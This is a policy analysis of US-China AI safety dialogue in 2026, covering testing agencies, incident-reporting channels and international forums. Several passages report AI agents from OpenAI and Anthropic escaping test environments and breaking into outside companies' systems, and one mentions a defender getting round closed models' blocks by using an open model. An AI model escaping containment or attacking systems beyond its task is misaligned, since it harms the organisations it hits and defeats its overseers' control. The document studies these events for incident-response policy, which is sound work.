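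Geopolitechs reports that China's science and industry ministries, planning commission and Cyberspace Administration all took part in the talks in support of the Foreign Ministry. China's delegation therefore included its AI regulators, but its America specialists led it. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel on risk. If that is right, the mismatch came from different aims as much as from a shortage of experts, and sending more engineers would have fixed only part of it.

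The Geneva channel met only once. Eight months later a new president took office and showed little interest in another meeting, which is enough to end a channel however well it is staffed. Asia Society's further claim that the channel ended "primarily" because of who staffed it is therefore harder to accept. The staffing probably did make the channel easier to drop, because no agency had come to rely on it for its daily work.

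MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to send senior officials and technical experts together, and to match the other side's rank, holds on either account. When they wrote in July, there was a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, but He Lifeng and Bessent led the September talks. That fixed the mismatch of rank but did not settle who would supply the technical expertise.

### CAISI's difficult year

CAISI should be the obvious agency to do the work on the American side. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and, unlike the Geneva channel, survived the change of administration, though under a new name. In 2026 it has had trouble keeping a director.

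In April the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, over his previous job at Anthropic, a company then in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned within months. The director of NIST has been acting head since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the same report.

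In June, officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models while they put a new executive order into effect. Members of Congress were asking about the silence by August, and it had not ended by early November. Some of its work continues, however. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a test that Scale AI published in October to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

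The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an order of 29 September, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

A change in who supervises the centre matters more than the name. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage CAISI. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated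 Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Moving the testers closer to decision-makers is one way to close the gap between expertise and authority, and some observers hope it will bring CAISI more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury inconvenient findings. Chinese officials would also find it easier to dismiss CAISI's results if they came from the president's own staff. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models as well as American ones, and Asia Society already considers it an awkward partner for Beijing because of the politics around those assessments.

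Leadership turnover is a more basic problem. A Chinese laboratory trying to build a working relationship with CAISI would have dealt with three directors between April and November.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main American attempt to decide which agencies do what. A stronger draft was ready on 21 May, but Trump dropped it hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after objections from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client briefing by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

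The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking, and fix a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
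3. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days thus come before even a limited release, and a public launch might follow much later. Developers may decline to take part at any step, and the order rules out using this procedure as the basis for a licence. Even so, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the procedure as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

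The order also gives CAISI's testing experts no formal role in deciding whether a model is covered. The NSA director makes that decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, and may consult others at the Pentagon. The list omits the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Commerce is consulted on the design of the procedure through NIST, but the order never names CAISI. The October plan could make up for this informally, since Cairncross and Kratsios are both on the list and CAISI's senior staff would work for them.

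For hacking, the United States has greatly narrowed the gap between expertise and authority, because the NSA has both technical skill and the power to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check on its mistakes and no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. That might reassure American companies, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, since these centres work for the US Defense Department.

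The larger difficulty for the Dialogue is that the NSA is an intelligence agency with a mission to attack foreign networks, including China's. It combines expertise with authority better than any other American body, but its mission makes it the least able to discuss its work with Chinese officials. Asia Society doubts that the NSA should take part in the early sessions.

Little is known about how the procedure is working. The 60 days ended on 1 August. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

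In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and answers to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent.

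With Bessent as a member, the Force could connect the Dialogue to domestic policy, which no American body clearly did before. But neither list includes anyone from the Commerce, Energy or State departments. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time that Trump had not specified what powers the Force would have.

### China's filing system

China has had a compulsory procedure for longer. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Asia Society calls this filing system the main clearance mechanism for generative AI in China. The Cyberspace Administration works on it with the national computer emergency response team and with similar units tied to the industry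 and public-security ministries.

| | US executive order | Chinese filing system |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Offering a service to the public |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes |
| Main concern | Cyberattacks | Online content and data |
| Who decides | Director of the NSA | Cyberspace Administration |

Either procedure could therefore miss a dangerous model. A Chinese laboratory could build a model with serious hacking ability and use it only internally, and the filing rules would not apply because the public had no access. An American company could build an equally capable model and not volunteer it for review.

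The Cyberspace Administration's priorities also reflect its place in the party. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. An official in that position has good reason to care whether a chatbot discusses forbidden politics, and may care less whether it can design a pathogen. Official interest in dangers like pathogen design is growing, and the government-backed risk framework now covers weapons and loss of control. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to add an article on AI that supports research and calls for better monitoring of risks, but the article does not create a body to test frontier models.

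The gap between technical expertise and legal authority is therefore wider in China than in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration has legal power and a working procedure but no known equivalent of the American classified tests. Shanghai AI Lab and a few other institutions can run serious evaluations, but they have no power over releases. Asia Society also sees no sign that they have arrangements with the security ministries to test models under secret conditions. They have no obvious American counterpart either, because CnAISDA, the association that links them, is a network, while the American CAISI is an agency.

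### Designs for a standing body

The September texts include a promise of dialogue but no permanent institution to run it. Three designs are plausible and could be combined: envoys who speak for the two leaders, working groups that pair agencies with similar jobs, and a small secretariat.

The two governments now work through envoys, Bessent and He Lifeng. An envoy with the president's trust can overrule a reluctant agency or agree a text in one evening, which no technical committee could do. But the arrangement depends on the people in it. Earlier economic dialogues between the two countries changed under successive US presidents. George W. Bush started one in 2006 under the treasury secretary, Barack Obama reorganised it in 2009 to include the State Department, and Trump replaced it in 2017 with a new set of talks that soon lapsed. In China, the Communist Party's next congress, due in 2027,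 could move He Lifeng, Cai Qi or Ding Xuexiang to other posts or into retirement.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer working groups and suggest they could grow into what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calls a trans-governmental network, in which regulators from different countries deal with each other directly and often. Such groups suit parallel action because each agency attends the meetings to do its own job better. They would still need political backing. A working group could agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, but more senior officials would have to decide what to do about it.

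CISA and China's computer emergency response team both deal with attacks on civilian networks, so they would be reasonable counterparts on cyber defence. CAISI would be the natural American host for general testing, but according to Asia Society, US officials, including those at CAISI, have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers.

Asia Society thinks technical exchange may be easiest to start on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. The Energy Department would be hard to leave out. Congress created the department's nuclear agency by law, and the agency's weapons work guarantees it a budget whoever is president. Secrecy is an obstacle, because much of what the agency's tests look for is classified.

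A secretariat would be the most modest of the three. It would keep the calendar, the agreed translations and the list of unfinished questions, so that a new official could pick up where the last one stopped. The closest precedent is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to deal with questions about their treaty on missile defences. Each side appointed a commissioner with a small staff, and they met at least twice a year. Because the treaty required it, the commission continued under presidents of both parties and outlasted the Soviet Union. It ended when the United States left the treaty in 2002. No treaty requires the Dialogue, so a jointly staffed office would be easy to close and easy for critics in Congress to attack. More realistically, each government could create a permanent post for a career official, and the two officials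 could keep identical records.

Of the three, working groups seem the most likely to survive a change of government, because career staff usually stay when a president leaves and their agencies have their own reasons to continue. This depends on the agency's position at home being secure, which is a reason to spread the work beyond CAISI. Envoys would also have to set the groups up, because neither country's specialists can authorise themselves to meet the other's. Bessent and He could sign a short paper that names the paired agencies and sets meeting dates beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A successor could still cancel the meetings, but would have to do so openly, whereas the Geneva channel ended because nobody arranged a second session.

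Talks that survive elections can still be stopped by a political dispute. The two militaries' talks on safety at sea have run since 1998, under five American presidents, and are about as technical and narrow as such talks get. Beijing still cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A working group on AI could be interrupted in the same way, possibly when the two sides most needed to talk.

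## Scientists, companies and international bodies as channels

At least one US-China dialogue on AI continued after Beijing broke off military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In a student prize essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Yaqi Li attributes the dialogue's survival partly to its funding by private foundations, which prevents either government from ending it by cutting a budget.

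Governments can still discourage people from taking part. Xiao writes that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet and need to be able to attend without fearing trouble over later travel. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, values the official Dialogue partly because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

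### What experts can do that officials cannot

David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, gives two reasons for holding it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Governments have "total deniability" about the experts' ideas, so a scholar can float one that would look like a concession if a diplomat raised it. Experts also have time to spend a hundred hours on one question, which serving officials do not.

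The participants spent some of that time on vocabulary. They found early on that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so a working group wrote a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions. Brookings and Tsinghua published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The two governments have just agreed to report "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" to each other, and they will need something like this glossary.

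Experts can also find out beforehand what the other side wants to talk about, but this is of little help if officials don't use what the experts learn. Such unofficial contact might have helped the mismatched delegations in Geneva in May 2024. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand that same month, DefenseScoop (2024) reported, but the official talks still went wrong.

The participants may also be too hopeful. In Kimmel's small poll, people from Track 2 and AI safety work rated progress on nearly every topic as more feasible than the former officials did. People who expect little from such meetings probably stop attending, and those who attend never have to persuade a reluctant agency.

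### Scientists' statements and the people who connect them

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together more scientists than foreign-policy experts. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started them near Oxford in October 2023. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and most ended with a signed statement.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 set red lines against building AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators or help people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the scientists asked for an international body and for developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross these lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out.

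The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. Its text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that people with few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It asks governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, backed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Neither government has gone that far, since the American procedure of June 2026 is voluntary and Chinese law has no such threshold.

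On the Chinese side, many of the institutions behind this work belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Asia Society lists six of its members:

- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-linked research body
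- CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry

The association does not test models itself, though some members do. Its influence comes from its patrons. Among them, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, does much of the work of connecting the two countries on AI safety. It wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab, has published research with the Carnegie Endowment, and ran the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. It also explains Chinese debates in English and, according to its *AI Safety in China*, released the 2026 edition of its annual survey in July. Much of what American readers know about Chinese AI safety comes through Concordia, so they would lose a major source of information if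 it had to stop.

### From a meeting to an official text

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear launches is the usual example of expert dialogue influencing governments. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, pointed out that the experts had agreed on this principle before the presidents endorsed it. Kahl had earlier been the Pentagon's top policy official and knew how such ideas reach a president. But the Pentagon had written the principle into its Nuclear Posture Review in 2022, before Kahl joined the dialogue. If the experts changed a government's mind, it was more likely China's, and outsiders can't easily see how Beijing decided.

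The proposal for an incident channel has a longer documented history. The Venice statement called for incident reporting in 2024. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both proposed in May 2026 that the two governments communicate about AI incidents. On 3 September Xiao suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Later that month Bessent said that Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Within days the mechanism appeared in both governments' texts.

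Experts had discussed the idea for two years before officials adopted it, but Bessent's team may not have taken it from them. Military hotlines are an obvious model, and a summer of accidents with AI agents had given officials their own reasons to want one. The experts' work probably made it easier for Beijing to agree, since Chinese scholars had already argued for the idea in public.

Scientists in China have a fairly direct route to policymakers. The Foreign Ministry lacks technical staff and relies on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, so some of the people at these meetings also advise the ministry. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Two months later, a government-backed risk framework covered loss of control. In May 2026,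 a leading state think tank cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, when it argued for working with Washington.

This closeness to the state also makes American participants wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or delivering an official message, though the message might be more useful to an American official.

The route from these dialogues to policy is longer in the United States. Li argues that the people who attend them and the people who brief congressional committees on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles, and that there is no channel for bringing the glossary's definitions to NIST. Influence in Washington therefore depends more on individuals who change jobs. Chris Meserole, for example, helped found the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, the main safety body of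 the American AI companies.

### What companies may tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members share safety practices, and in 2025 they agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities in their models. Other companies also get the method behind Anthropic's nuclear filters through the Forum. No Chinese laboratory is a member.

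In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that CAICT had helped to organise. They promised to keep safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. CnAISDA issued a slightly stronger version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The same article found that no Chinese company had yet fulfilled the commitments that developers from several countries made in Seoul in 2024, which include publishing the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. Compliance by companies elsewhere was also "patchy".

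The two groups could exchange information, but American export rules limit what they can tell each other. The rules cover knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer who explains unpublished technology to a foreigner on a video call is exporting it. They do not cover anything the company has published openly. For unpublished technology, much depends on who receives it, because the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.

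| What an American laboratory wants to do | If the Chinese laboratory is not on the Entity List | If it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety test on its website | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explain unpublished technical details in private | Often allowed, unless the technology is controlled or has a military use | Needs a licence, which the government will probably refuse |
| Agree that both will delay their next model | Serious risk under competition law | The same risk |

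Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list in March 2025, under Trump, although Asia Society attributes the listing to Biden. The academy belongs to CnAISDA and had co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Beijing a year earlier. Americans may still meet its researchers, listen to them and discuss published work. But a cautious company lawyer will often find it simpler to advise against going, so the listing probably prevents some legal contact too. An exemption offers a partial way round this by allowing Americans to share some less sensitive technology with listed organisations while they work together on a technical standard for publication.

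Sanctions could restrict contact with Chinese laboratories even more. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies after one of them, Moonshot AI, released its model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. If the Treasury froze a laboratory's assets, Americans could do almost no business with it, and a joint safety workshop would be very hard to arrange. Bessent, who leads the Dialogue, also controls one of the tools most likely to keep Chinese laboratories out of it.

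Chinese law also restricts what laboratories can share abroad. Under rules in force since September 2021, anyone who finds an unpublished software flaw may not pass the details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. So if a Chinese model found a flaw in Windows, the model's developer could tell Microsoft but not Anthropic. Other Chinese laws require a government review before companies send "important data" abroad.

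Competition law generally allows rivals to share safety information but is strict about agreements to limit output. American competition authorities advised in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. A pact between rivals to hold back their models for six months would be far riskier legally, because it would restrict what customers could buy. China's Anti-Monopoly Law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, though it allows some exemptions in the public interest. Companies therefore can't safely arrange a joint slowdown without a government's order or approval.

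The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, urged governments to act when they addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding verification and a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the standards the two executives have in mind, which is a reason to treat their advice with some care.

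Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, told the Council the same day about Chinese help his company had received without any agreement. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in the summer. Delangue said his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Xiao identifies its developer as Z.ai, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Hugging Face did not have to contact Z.ai, because anyone can download the model.

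### The international bodies

Five international efforts deal with the safety of advanced AI, and none of them can bind either government.

| Body | Members | Powers | 2026 activity | Do both governments take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Began with nine countries and the EU | Develops and compares tests | First year under a new name that omits "safety" | No, only the United States |
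| International AI Safety Report | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisers | Reviews evidence | New edition in February | China does; the United States declined to back the new edition |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations | First report in July | Experts sit on it, not governments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discussion only | First session, Geneva, 6–7 July | Yes, but the United States sent working-level officials |
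| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 countries have signed its founding agreement | Meant to promote cooperation on development, rules and standards | Launched in Shanghai in July | No, only China |

The network of safety institutes has the most practical expertise because its members test models, but it is also the channel that leaves China out. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the US government, which dislikes the word "safety". It could also one day make it easier to include Chinese evaluators who want to discuss measurement and avoid politics, but there is no sign of an invitation so far.

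The International AI Safety Report has done the most to give both sides a common picture of the risks. The countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Government-nominated advisers give technical feedback but do not endorse any policy (Bengio 2026). Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a personal newsletter, criticised the United States for refusing to support the report. People still use the report despite this refusal. Xiao, for instance, proposes that the Dialogue organise its agenda around the report's three categories: misuse, malfunction and risks to society as a whole.

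The UN's Global Dialogue is the only one of these bodies where both governments sit as members. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the White House sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser, whose remarks emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues also report that experts at a July discussion saw different forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the two scientific reviews. But some of the agreement comes from the same people, since Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped to found IDAIS.

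WAICO is a Chinese project that Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and Xi promoted at that year's APEC summit. No major Western democracy has joined. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that steps taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". Some people in Washington see WAICO as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and other AI supplies. While that view persists, the United States is very unlikely to join WAICO.

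Edelman often hears calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He doubts one body could do the job, because international organisations tend to be even slower than governments, and private companies, not states, build most AI.

### Third countries and the choice of forum

Other countries can offer a place to meet. Brookings and Tsinghua held their in-person rounds outside the United States and China, and Xiao considers such venues essential. Singapore has gone furthest as a host. A conference there in April 2025 led to an agreed list of research priorities with 88 signatories, some of them Chinese, from 11 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and CAICT. Singapore also belongs to the network of safety institutes, so it can discuss testing with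 both sides. However, American export rules apply to a private conversation in Singapore just as they do to one in Beijing.

With so many forums, each government can choose the ones that suit it. China can point to the UN and WAICO as proof that it supports global rules, and the United States can work with allies in the network, without either accepting anything the other proposed. A government under pressure in one forum can say that the matter belongs in another.

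This is a serious problem for rules, because a rule that only one of the two leading AI powers accepts will not restrain the other. It matters much less for sharing information, because a test method from a London laboratory can reach Shanghai through a published paper, a workshop in Singapore or a scientist who attends both. The overlap also gave experts somewhere to meet during the two years when officials were not talking.

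Meserole argued for starting with two countries because nuclear norms had begun between the superpowers and then spread to others. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons could spread the same way. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia and then take it to the UN. If the others agreed, the United States and China would have set an international rule without first having to settle which forum should write it.

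## How an AI incident channel would work

Most public information about the incident channel comes from Washington. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent went to the New York talks in September with a proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. EconoTimes reported that in November Bessent described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

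These descriptions don't cover the same events. Any model could threaten national security, but "its own models" might exclude a Chinese open-weight model that a criminal gang runs in a third country. Neither government has announced who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be, or what should follow a warning. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

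Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, set one limit for the American side after the September summit, when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A simple warning line would stay within that limit.

### From detection to follow-up

A warning would have to get through six steps: detection, a report to the government, grading, a message, an acknowledgement and a follow-up.

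An incident channel depends on laboratories checking their own records, because incidents can be hard to detect. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agent was behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI's Agent Escaped Its Testing Ground and Hacked Hugging Face*. Torres (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Models Broke Containment, Hit 3 Companies* that Anthropic found three similar cases only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

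The developer must then tell its government, but American reporting rules are haphazard. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found no comprehensive federal AI law. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Those reports go to state officials, who would have to pass them on to whoever runs the channel. China's guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels, but they are not binding.

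State laws can also miss incidents that matter a great deal between rivals. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but cannot see what the thief does next.

At the grading step, officials decide which reports are serious enough to send to the other government. They could easily send too many. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If the total were 30,000 and officials passed on one in a thousand, Beijing would still receive 30 warnings.

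Gomez and colleagues propose a filter that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit only an alert, and those that officials can discard. It counts small incidents together if they share a cause. In a trial on ten cases, it escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. American and Chinese officials might well want to hear about one of the discarded cases, an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin. Another discarded case concerned military targeting, which the filter excludes, so the two militaries would need their own line for such cases.

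The first message should be short enough to send before anyone knows all the facts. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its models had reached more organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). An official who waited for a complete list of affected organisations would have sent the warning too late. A form with numbered fields would reduce mistakes in translation. The two governments could model it on the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, to which both belong. The convention lists what a government must tell its neighbours, including the time, place and likely cause of an accident.

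The receiving side has to know that the message is real. AI can now imitate an official's voice well enough to make an ordinary phone call risky, so an encrypted text line would be safer. The receiving side should acknowledge the message within minutes, but a Chinese duty officer may not be able to respond that quickly. Freeman and McFarland (2026) explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that lower-level Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. They usually wait for the top leadership to settle on a response, which can take days. A system that lets an officer confirm receipt without replying, an idea the paper takes from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, would partly avoid this problem.

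Finally, both sides need to exchange updates, answer questions and close the case. Godek and Elmgren also propose a joint review afterwards. Follow-up could fail for ordinary reasons, such as a company's lawyers advising it to stop talking. If nobody sends a closing message, the other government may keep its networks on alert days after the danger has ended.

### What to report, and how soon

Karson and Koh give the most detailed public proposal for the channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. The channel would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, and the two governments would handle blame and intelligence through other contacts. Karson and Koh suggest that the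 State Department run the American end with CAISI's help, and that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration work together on the Chinese end.

A definition that covers only incidents requiring a large-scale response is probably too narrow. If an American AI agent got into one Chinese hospital's computers and damaged nothing, no large-scale response would be needed, but Chinese investigators could still take it for espionage. The channel should therefore cover any uncontrolled AI system that reaches the other country's computers, even if it does no damage.

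The filter that Gomez and colleagues propose escalates the most serious cases immediately, even before anyone is hurt. These are cases where a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model. The rule is analogous to the World Health Organization's requirement that governments report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

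The table below combines these proposals. The deadlines are suggestions, and each starts when the sending government has a credible report.

| Incident | What the first message would contain | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled AI system has reached computers in the other country | When it began, which addresses it contacted, whether it is still running, how to block it | 6 hours |
| A malfunctioning or compromised AI system is disrupting power, hospitals or other vital services across borders | Services affected, the likely spread, steps that have limited the damage | 6 hours |
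| A third party has stolen a frontier model | Date of the theft, the general kind of danger, where the model may have gone | 24 hours |
| A model has given someone serious help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | Kind of weapon, the country the person may be in, whether police have found them | 24 hours |
| A near miss has revealed a weakness that other developers may share | General description of the failure and of the repair | Next monthly exchange |

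A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Warnings about flaws in widely used software would need a separate arrangement, because they have to reach the people who can fix it.

Domestic rules allow more time than the six-hour deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These limits suit a regulator who will investigate afterwards, but a government watching an intruder move through its networks may have to decide within hours whether it is under attack.

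If the deadline starts when the government learns of an incident, a laboratory could postpone it by delaying its report to the government. Starting the deadline at the laboratory's first suspicion would close this gap but cause many more false alarms.

### The record of earlier lines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. Lawfare recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's runner to carry its messages. The hotline used text from the start, which gave leaders time to read and think. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock.

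The two governments later used the hotline dozens of times, according to Freeman and McFarland. One message from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 resembles what an AI channel would carry. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off Egypt, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier that American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

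The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, do more routine work. Their staff exchange notices about missile launches and other military matters in fixed formats. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty alone. But the traffic depended heavily on that treaty. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending the treaty's notices, though it said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

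The American and Chinese leaders have had a secure telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries agreed on another in 2008. China did not respond promptly to American officials after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh write that American calls went unanswered both times, whereas Freeman and McFarland write that President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days in 1999 and that the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador in 2001.

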